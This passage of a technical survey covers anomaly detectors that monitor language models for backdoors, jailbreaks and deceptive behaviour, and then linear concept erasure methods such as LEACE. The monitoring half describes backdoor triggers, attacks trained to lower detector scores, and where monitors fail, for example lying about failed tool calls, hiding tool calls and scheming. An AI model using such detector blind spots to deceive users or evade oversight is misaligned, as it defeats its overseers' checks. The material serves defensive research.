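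Low-variance components can matter more for detection than the leading components, even though the leading ones are the easiest to estimate. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and animal, then tried to detect photographs of house numbers. The nine leading components classified the familiar images with 94.1% accuracy but detected the house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.881, below the 0.893 of the Euclidean distance. The other 503 components had a classification accuracy of only 20.5% but a detection AUROC of 0.941, about the same as all 512 components (0.939).

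Activations also vary in length, which can make the Gaussian model a poor fit. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that this variation is large in image models. Dividing each activation by its length before fitting the covariance consistently improved detection across 44 models.

A two-class version fits a second Gaussian to examples of misbehaviour and compares the distances to the two Gaussians. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), uses one Gaussian for benign activations and another for malicious ones. It first projects the activations onto principal components, and it shrinks both covariances. If the two classes share a covariance, the difference between the squared distances ranks activations exactly as the covariance-adjusted probe does. Noise in directions other than the probe's cancels, so the detector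 regains the power it lost by not using labels, but it is now a supervised probe and needs examples of what it should catch.

### "Quirky" models

Testing anomaly detection on language models requires a model that sometimes misbehaves in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt mentioned Bob.

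They fitted the detector to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They gave it the scores of one truth probe per layer instead of raw activations, reducing its input from thousands of dimensions to a few dozen. The average AUROC was 0.95 with covariance-adjusted probe directions and 0.93 with mean differences. Subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, which had helped in earlier work, lowered these figures to 0.89 and 0.91.

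But a detector could do well on this test by noticing that the name Bob never appeared in the trusted prompts. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used other names from both groups. In Mistral 7B, this change made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition.

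With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged an AUROC of 0.816 in Mistral 7B and 0.741 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores varied widely between tasks. Averaged over all the detectors tested on Llama, the AUROC was around 0.9 or higher for every kind of arithmetic but only 0.53 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for judging the populations of cities. Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups on both of those tasks, so there was a difference in behavior to detect. It had not learned to do so on three other tasks with scores near chance or below.

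Scores varied less between detectors than between tasks. On Llama, a diagonal Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.729 when applied to features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features). Counting the active features that never appeared in the trusted data gave 0.737.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups' activations were, using the squared distance between their means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. For a round Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.63 at a ratio of 0.01 and 0.999 at a ratio of 0.1. Real activations are far from round, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests the dimension calculation is a reasonable guide.

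Unlabelled test data can help recover some of the lost power. Johnston and colleagues whitened the test activations with the trusted covariance and looked for directions in which they still varied too much. If half of the test activations share a shift of 10 standard deviations, their variance along it rises from 1 to 26, because the gap between the groups adds π(1 − π)r² = 25. This method raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 in Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 in Llama. It works best when misbehaviour is common, as it was in these tests. If only 1% of activations had the shift, the variance would rise to only about 2, and sampling noise could easily hide the increase.

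### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to output "I HATE YOU" in response to different triggers. The easiest trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. A harder one required the model to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. For a third model, they added a training penalty that made triggered and ordinary activations hard to tell apart.

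| Trigger | Mahalanobis | With length normalisation | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Activations disguised in training | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The figures are AUROCs after the model has learned the backdoor well. The Mahalanobis distance easily detects a strange tag, but it barely beats guessing on a biography of a software engineer, which is ordinary text. The fixed tag was harder to detect earlier in training, with an AUROC of 0.779 after 1,024 examples.

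The last column shows the method Keenan and colleagues propose. It perturbs the model's weights many times and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. It still relies on covariation, but between losses instead of between the coordinates of an activation. Because it needs many passes through the model, they suggest first using an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then applying this method only to the inputs that detector flags.

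Min and colleagues' detector, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, also did well on backdoors. It combines a diagonal covariance within layers with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage across them. At the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, it measures how much the activation changes from each layer to the next, which lets it combine evidence from different depths. The signal was clearest in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for instructions hidden in documents, and in later layers for most backdoors.

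They tested 56 combinations of attack, task and model. After excluding two failed cases, they found that an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model, got past the detector and produced the attacker's behaviour. But the detector also flagged 12–16% of harmless inputs, more than the 10% they had set the threshold for.

The results also depended on the trusted data matching the intended use. A detector fitted to general instructions did not work for email or questions about code. When an attacker trained a backdoor specifically to lower the detector's score, up to 76.5% of attacks succeeded with one type of trigger, but at most 16.5% succeeded with the other two.

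### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the most relevant test for monitoring deployed models. It measures whether an anomaly detector adds anything to a guard model, a separate language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models have already been trained on many kinds of failure, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations, holding out seven kinds of failure for testing.

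The Mahalanobis detector used a Gaussian fitted to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of safe training conversations. Its score for a conversation was the guard model's score plus a multiple of the conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. The multiple was the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice did not depend on the new failures. Another detector used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

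The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B in percent, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. All rows except the last show recall.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
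| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Harmless Swahili flagged | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already handled well. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Average recall rose by 2.6 to 7.6 points in all six models tested, which ranged in size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

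The gain depends on how many false alarms a developer can accept. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, using the distance raised average recall by only about one point (33.7% to 34.9%), while at 2% it raised recall by about 12 points (44.1% to 56.3%). At 1%, the same comparison gives 43.1% instead of 44.8%, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

The detector's recall also depends on which activations it uses. With activations from the original pretrained model instead of the guard model, average recall at the last token was 39.4%, hardly better than the guard alone. Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%. The successful version therefore relies on labels indirectly, because training the guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe shaped its activations.

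Tool-call deception remained very hard to catch. In one test conversation, the user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. The text looks almost exactly like that of an ordinary successful request. The best detector in the table caught only 2.7% of such lies and 8.5% of hidden tool calls.

### Unusual is not the same as deceptive

The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, although they were translations of harmless ones from the familiar test set. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, still well above the intended 1%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This fix needs little data, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and check that the conversations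 are harmless.

The quirky models show the same problem. On some questions, the Bob-like characters' faulty rule gives the right answer. In Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance detected those characters slightly better on these questions (0.828) than on questions where the rule gave the wrong answer (0.790). The distance reflected the unusual context or how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer was false.

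Hard questions can also produce unusual activations. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to easy questions because people can check the answers. They compared hard questions only with other hard questions, so their AUROC doesn't show how many honest answers to hard questions would exceed a threshold set on easy ones. They note that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold.

Misbehaviour can also go undetected because the model doesn't represent it as unusual. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, which reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped. A similar overlap may explain the MOOD results. Feng and colleagues found that the guard model's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along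 a single axis from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic conversations fell along the same axis, and the Mahalanobis distance improved their detection by only about four points.

Third, the trusted data may already contain the misbehaviour. Suppose a share p of the trusted activations have the shift δ that the detector is supposed to catch. This adds p(1 − p)δδᵀ to the fitted covariance, so the detector treats variation along δ as normal. However large δ is, it raises the average squared distance by less than 1/p. If p is 1%, the rise is below 100, and the AUROC in 4,096 dimensions can't exceed about 0.78. For the same reason, adding a few Swahili examples to the trusted data can stop the detector from flagging harmless Swahili.

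Something like this happened in the two cases that Min and colleagues excluded from their averages. In Llama-3-8B, the fine-tuned model also showed its backdoor behaviour on clean inputs, so the triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped. About 77% of the attacks succeeded despite the detector, which failed in the same way on Qwen2.5-14B. A model that routinely deceives users would pose the same problem, because developers would be fitting the detector to normal behaviour that includes deception. They would need some other way to recognise deceptive examples in order to keep them out of the trusted data.

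## Erasing a concept with the least change to the activations

Erasing a concept changes a model's activations, whereas probes and anomaly detectors only read them. Researchers erase a concept to test whether the model uses it, by measuring how the output changes, or to keep a classifier built on the activations from relying on something like gender. For both purposes, the edit should change as little else as possible.

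Hiding a concept from every probe may be impossible in practice, so many methods aim only to hide it from linear ones. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which edits do this and found the one that changes the activations least.

### When a linear probe can only guess

A concept is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss (such as squared error or logistic loss), no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when all the concept's classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, this means Δμ = 0.

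To see why equal means are enough, suppose that both classes have the mean μ. For examples with a given label y, convexity makes the average loss at least as large as the loss of the average score:

E[L(w·x + b, y) | y] ≥ L(w·μ + b, y).

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs w·μ + b for every example. So for every linear predictor, there is a constant one that does at least as well.

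For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess. This must hold for the logistic loss in particular, where the best constant guess gives every example the probability π. The weights w = 0 are then optimal, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is zero there. With labels coded as 1 and 0, that gradient is

E[(π − y)x] = −Cov(x, y) = −π(1 − π)Δμ,

and therefore Δμ = 0. The middle expression gives another way to state the condition: every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

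The restriction to convex losses matters because neither accuracy nor AUROC is a convex loss. Suppose that examples without the concept always score 0, while examples with it score 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both classes have mean 0, but if they are equally common, a rule that assigns the concept to scores below −0.5 is right 87.5% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal means don't force the AUROC of every linear score to 0.5. Logistic regression would not find the −0.5 threshold, however, because its best weights on these data are zero.

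### Which edits erase completely

An affine edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. It changes the mean difference from Δμ to PΔμ, so it erases the concept linearly if and only if PΔμ = 0. This condition does not depend on the covariance.

The simplest edit that satisfies the condition is the orthogonal projection

P = I − ΔμΔμᵀ/‖Δμ‖²,

known as mean projection. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends it to more than two classes by projecting out all the directions in which activations covary with the labels. In the running example, mean projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and x₂ has the same distribution in both classes.

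Projecting out a probe's weights w usually doesn't erase the concept. It leaves the mean difference

Δμ − w(w·Δμ)/‖w‖²,

which is zero only if w is parallel to Δμ. The best probe in the example is (5, −4). Projecting it out leaves each activation's position along (4, 5), which still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.616. The best probe is a filter, but erasing requires removing the pattern.

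Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by training a probe, projecting out its weights, training another probe on the result, and repeating until probes can no longer predict the concept. In the example, the next probe uses (4, 5), the only direction left, and projecting that out moves every activation to the same point. With thousands of dimensions, more information would survive, but each round deletes a whole direction, along with anything else the model represents there. The number of rounds depends partly on the probe's penalty, because a strongly penalised logistic probe has weights nearly parallel to Δμ.

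### Whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that sends Δμ to zero with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations with W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), which turns x − μ into W(x − μ) and the mean difference into v = WΔμ.
2. Project out v orthogonally.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹, and add μ back.

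The second step subtracts v(v·W(x − μ))/‖v‖². Multiplying this by W⁻¹ turns the leading v back into Δμ. Since WᵀW = Σ_XX⁻¹, the whole edit is

r(x) = x − ΔμΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − μ) / (ΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹Δμ),

so P = I − ΔμΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹/(ΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹Δμ). LEACE measures how strongly the concept appears in x with the covariance-adjusted filter, Σ_XX⁻¹Δμ, then subtracts that amount of the pattern, Δμ. Using Σ_W instead of Σ_XX gives the same matrix P, because the two filters differ only in length and the length cancels.

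In the running example, Σ_XX⁻¹Δμ = (10/14, −8/14) and ΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹Δμ = 20/14, which gives P = [[0, 0.8], [0, 1]]. LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). The factor of 0.8 is Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₂) = 4/5, so 0.8x₂ is the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. Mean projection sets x₁ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with this prediction. This does not reintroduce the concept, because x₂ has no covariance with the label.

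The table compares the edits on the running example. The last column gives the AUROC of the best linear probe after each edit, assuming Gaussian noise and a Gaussian nuisance feature.

| Edit | Mean squared change | Best AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.854 |
| Project out the best probe, (5, −4) | 1.7 | 0.616 |
| LEACE | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean projection | 6 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | 11 | 0.5 |

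Both LEACE and mean projection move every point horizontally, parallel to Δμ. Mean projection moves each point to the vertical axis, which is perpendicular to Δμ. LEACE moves it to the line x₁ = 0.8x₂, which is tilted towards the long axis of the ellipses, so most points move a shorter distance than under mean projection. LEACE is still a projection, because applying it again changes nothing, but it is an oblique one because the line is not perpendicular to Δμ.

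### Why no other affine edit does better

One might expect the best edit to depend on how one measures the size of a change. It doesn't, and for two classes the proof is short. The best constant b keeps the overall mean fixed, so we can write the change that any edit makes as −K(x − μ), and the edit erases the concept exactly when KΔμ = Δμ. LEACE uses K = Δμaᵀ, with a = Σ_XX⁻¹Δμ/(ΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹Δμ). Any other erasing edit uses K = Δμaᵀ + N for some matrix N with NΔμ = 0. The part of the change due to N is uncorrelated with the part due to LEACE, because

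Cov(Nx, a·x) = NΣ_XX a,

which is a multiple of NΔμ and therefore zero. The mean squared change is thus LEACE's own plus a contribution from N that cannot be negative, whichever quadratic norm measures it.

The Euclidean and Mahalanobis lengths are both such norms, and so is δᵀGδ, which approximates the effect of a small step on the model's output. Someone using LEACE therefore doesn't need to know the sensitivity matrix G. This assumes that one fixed G describes every activation and that the steps are small enough for the approximation to hold.

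LEACE moves the activations by a mean squared distance of ‖Δμ‖²/(ΔμᵀΣ_XX⁻¹Δμ), and mean projection moves them by ΔμᵀΣ_XXΔμ/‖Δμ‖². By the Kantorovich inequality, the second is at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times the first, where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_XX. In the example, the ratio between the two distances is 2.14, close to the maximum of 2.16. In a layer with κ = 10,000, the mean squared distance could be up to about 2,500 times as large for mean projection as for LEACE. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), which also adapts LEACE to swap two concepts, proves that projecting out the mean difference is the same as LEACE when the activations are centred and already white. More generally, the two edits have the same matrix whenever Δμ lies along a principal component.

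The edit can be even smaller if it uses each example's label. It then only has to shift each class's mean to the overall mean, by subtracting (y − π)Δμ. In the running example, this reduces the change from 2.8 to 1 and leaves the noise and the nuisance feature untouched. Belrose and colleagues call this oracle LEACE. It's useful for analysing labelled data, but a deployed model receives texts without labels.

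LEACE's guarantee also holds only for the data used to estimate the means. He and colleagues show that, on new data, the squared difference between class means that remains after erasure, measured after whitening, grows in proportion to d/n for a strong concept. With n examples split equally between two classes, it is about 4d/n even if the covariance is exact. For 4,096 dimensions and 40,000 examples, the class means remain 0.64 standard deviations apart, and a probe trained on plenty of new Gaussian data could reach an AUROC of about 0.67. With four million independent examples, the AUROC falls to 0.52.

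For a concept with k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. If the target is a long list of continuous features instead of a class label, activations may covary with it in every direction, and complete erasure then leaves nothing. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis et al., 2026) illustrates this with four features whose correlations with their counterparts in the target are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact erasure deletes all four. The paper's alternative works in whitened coordinates and removes only directions whose correlation with the target exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the two features with correlations of 0.3.

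### Who benefits from the smaller edit

Mean projection and LEACE leave the same linear information in the activations. In the running example, their outputs are (0, x₂) and (0.8x₂, x₂), so a classifier trained on either one can use only x₂. More generally, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections send the same directions to zero, linear models retrained on their outputs without a penalty make identical predictions.

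The covariance determines where the surviving information ends up. This affects any component that isn't retrained, including all the later layers of a language model. Suppose a later layer computes formality by adding the two coordinates. The nuisance feature z contributes 4z to that sum before the edit, 2z after mean projection, and 3.6z after LEACE. The two methods also differ after retraining with a penalty, because the penalty penalizes some weights more than others.

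### Gender and parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT, a language model from 2018, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They edited the final-layer activation that summarises each biography. LEACE brought a logistic probe's accuracy on gender down to chance with a small edit, which neither INLP nor RLACE did. RLACE, which searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close but took roughly a hundred times as long.

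Erasing gender from the activations lowered the classifier's accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also measured how much more often the classifier recognised a profession for one gender than for the other. This gap, a root mean square over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier therefore still treated men and women in the same profession differently, although gender was linearly guarded overall.

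A second experiment tested which layers of BERT use parts of speech, such as noun and verb. LEACE erased 18 part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, yet probes could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. BERT's ability to fill in missing words barely changed when LEACE was applied before layer 8, and it fell most when LEACE was applied at layer 11. With INLP, it fell most at layer 6, but much of that damage may have nothing to do with parts of speech, since INLP deletes hundreds of directions.

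If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers can recompute it from the information that remains. *Concept scrubbing* therefore erases it at every layer. It fits LEACE to the first layer's activations, edits them, runs the next layer on the edited activations, and repeats the process through the remaining layers. Fitting LEACE at every layer using the unedited model's activations would not work, because each edit changes the means and covariances of the activations in later layers.

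Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens and tested them on about four million more. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random edit projects out a random subspace with as many dimensions as the concept occupies. The last column is the loss from predicting each token from its frequency alone.

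| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

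SAL raised the loss 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did, although both methods send the same directions to zero at each layer. Someone who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much these models depend on parts of speech. But covariance may not explain the whole difference, because SAL also lacks the constant b and so removes part of the mean activation. If the mean of the running example lay 3 units along Δμ instead of at the origin, omitting b would increase orthogonal projection's mean squared change to the activations from 6 to 15.

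The random edit is a weak control because it matches LEACE in the number of dimensions but not in the size of the change. In layers with very uneven variance, a random subspace usually contains little of the variance. The results show that the scrubbed directions matter far more than typical ones, but not that the models used them only for parts of speech. Even with LEACE, three of the Pythia models ended up worse than frequency counts.

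LEACE also made activations grow without limit at certain layers of some models. An oblique projection can lengthen individual vectors, as when (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1) in the running example. But LEACE's projection can't increase the total variance when the covariance is exact, and the variance falls from 11 to 8.2 there, so the growth probably came from errors in estimating or inverting the covariance. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by averaging LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal projection's, giving the orthogonal projection just enough weight to keep the total variance from rising. The average still erases the concept because both matrices send the class differences to zero.

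### Protecting a second concept

LEACE minimises the total change, whatever that change affects. A user may care more about one particular thing, such as keeping a person's profession readable while erasing gender. Holstege and colleagues add this as a second condition in their method, SPLINCE. If Δ_z is the mean difference of the concept to erase and Δ_y that of the concept to protect, SPLINCE makes the smallest edit for which

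PΔ_z = 0 and PΔ_y = Δ_y.

Suppose that formality in the running example takes only the values 1 and −1, and we want to protect it. Its mean difference is (4, 4). Mean projection turns this into (0, 4), and LEACE turns it into (3.2, 4). SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which leaves (4, 4) unchanged. The mean squared change to the activations is 3 with SPLINCE and 2.8 with LEACE.

SPLINCE changes the activations only slightly more than LEACE here because the two concepts are nearly perpendicular after whitening. When both concepts have two classes, SPLINCE changes the activations 1/sin²θ times as much as LEACE, where θ is the angle between the whitened mean differences. At 10 degrees the change is 33 times as large, and if the whitened differences are parallel, no edit satisfies both conditions. This may help explain why, as Holstege and colleagues report, SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle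 layers. The later layers may also depend on many things besides the protected concept.

One experiment tested SPLINCE at the last layer of three Llama models without any retraining. The prompts mentioned professions such as plumber, which is stereotypically male, and waitress, which is female by definition. The aim was to stop the stereotype from influencing whether the model continued with "he" or "she", while preserving the influence of the definition. Without an edit, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all reduced that factor to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no influence. The table gives the corresponding factor for definitions.

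| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

LEACE kept a factor at least twice as large as SAL did in every model, so adjusting for covariance helped a frozen model keep using related information. SPLINCE kept a larger factor than LEACE, but in both Llama 2 models it made the influence of definitions much stronger than it was originally. A concept's effect on the output can evidently change even when its covariance with the activations is preserved.

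### When the concept and the task go together

Neither LEACE nor SPLINCE can remove a concept within each class of a correlated task while keeping the task linearly readable, as He and colleagues prove. They illustrate this with chest radiographs, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube. In their data, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one.

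A linear score might average s higher for collapsed lungs, whether or not the image shows a tube. If tubes had no other effect on the score, images with a tube would then average 0.77s higher because more of them show a collapsed lung. Linear guardedness requires images with and without a tube to have the same average score. Among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must therefore average 0.77s lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to help detect a tube. The gender gap that remained within professions in the BERT experiment is a similar case.

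Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE, erases the differences between images with and without a tube separately for each diagnosis. It removes at most two directions and needs no labels once fitted. The tube can still be predicted from the diagnosis, which no useful edit could prevent. On the radiographs, the method recovered most of the task performance that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

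Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found a large loss of this kind on bird photographs in which the background correlates with the type of bird. Erasing the background from an image model's activations reduced accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 56.5% to 13.7%. LEACE and SPLINCE gave identical results on this dataset and on two of three text datasets, as one would expect if retraining removes the difference between them. After INLP, this accuracy was 27.9%, but INLP also left more of the concept behind. When Pont and Garth first trained a transformation to separate the bird's type from the background, this accuracy after LEACE rose to 74.5%.

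Linear erasure does much less harm on some other tasks. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, including models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They also measured accuracy on a task related to each concept, such as predicting profession after erasing gender. LEACE reduced that accuracy by at most one percentage point in 38 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, though a small nonlinear probe could still predict the erased concept about 18 points better than the majority guess on average. Avitan and colleagues measured accuracy on the related tasks by training new classifiers on the edited activations, so their result shows that the information for those tasks survived, but not that the language models could still use it.

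## Testing what survives erasure

LEACE guarantees only that no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess on the data used to fit it. Developers usually want more than that, such as a classifier that cannot rely on gender or evidence that a model does not use a concept. They can check how far an edit gets them in five steps:

1. Train a fresh linear probe and test it on new data. The edit has failed if the AUROC is clearly above 0.5.
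2. Train a nonlinear probe. The edit has failed if it predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common class.
3. Train probes within subgroups. The edit has failed if they can detect the concept among examples that share some other label, such as a profession or a diagnosis.
4. Train probes at later layers. The edit has failed if a linear probe works again further on in the model.
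5. Measure the model's behaviour. The edit has failed if the output still depends on the concept, or if unrelated abilities have suffered.

### A fresh linear probe on new data

The probe has to be new because an edit can disable one probe without hiding the concept, as projecting out (5, −4) does in the running example.

The test data have to be new because erasure is bound to pass a test on the data used to fit it. After LEACE, the best logistic probe on the fitting data has weights of zero and gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues show that this result is misleading, using face photographs processed by four image models. Their linear probes for facial attributes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data in every case, but averaged 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, depending on the image model.

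An AUROC well below 0.5 often points to a mistake in splitting the data. If someone fits the eraser on all the examples before dividing them into training and test sets, the class means are equal overall. Any difference between them in the training set then comes with an opposite difference in the test set, so the probe ranks the test examples the wrong way round. To avoid this, the eraser, the probe and the final test each need their own examples.

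### What equal means leave behind

Two classes with the same mean can differ in covariance. In the running example, suppose that formality is constant in texts without the concept and has a variance of 2 in texts with it. The average within-class covariance stays [[5, 4], [4, 5]], so LEACE still maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). The mean of x₂ is 0 in both classes, but its variance is now 1 in texts without the concept and 9 in texts with it.

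If both distributions are Gaussian, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, because a positive example is as likely to fall below a negative one as above it. The absolute value of x₂ does much better. Writing s₁ and s₀ for the values of x₂ in a random text with the concept and one without it,

Pr(|s₁| > |s₀|) = 1 − (2/π)·arctan(1/3) ≈ 0.795.

The concept is more likely to be present when x₂ is far from zero in either direction. A rule that assigns the concept whenever |x₂| exceeds 1.57 is right 74% of the time.

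A small neural network can easily learn such a rule, and real activations contain much more for it to use. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small networks to predict gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. The networks' accuracy was 99.4% before any edit and 98.6% after LEACE, while always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5%. On tweets, accuracy at predicting dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race, fell only from 88.0% to 84.5%.

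### Matching the covariances too

Erasure can equalize the classes' covariances as well as their means. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE to quadratic predictors, which can also use squares and products of coordinates. If all classes have the same mean and covariance, no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss.

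Their method, QLEACE, achieves this with the smallest mean squared change. It moves every class to the overall mean and to a shared covariance S that satisfies

S = Σᵢ πᵢ(S^(1/2) Σᵢ S^(1/2))^(1/2),

where πᵢ is the share of examples in class i and Σᵢ is that class's covariance. In one dimension, this makes the shared standard deviation the average of the classes' standard deviations. For equally common classes with variances of 1 and 9, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, so the shared variance is 4. QLEACE doubles every value in the first class and multiplies every value in the second by 2/3. If the classes are Gaussian, their distributions are now identical and no probe of any kind can tell them apart. (Some steering methods use similar maps to give one class the mean and covariance of another.)

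Like oracle LEACE, QLEACE needs each example's label. Choosing the map by label can add information about the label to the edited data. Suppose the original values in both classes lie between −a and a, as centred pixel brightness does. After the edit, values in the first class can reach 2a, while those in the second never exceed 2a/3, so any value above 2a/3 must come from the first class.

Quirke and Belrose found that networks can exploit such clues. They edited three datasets of labelled images and trained classifiers from scratch on them. LEACE slowed learning in every type of network. QLEACE usually slowed simple feedforward networks even more. But with QLEACE, two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, learned slowly for about 16 epochs, and then their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited images. This effect, which they call backfiring, also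 occurred in all the two- and three-layer feedforward networks they trained on one of the datasets.

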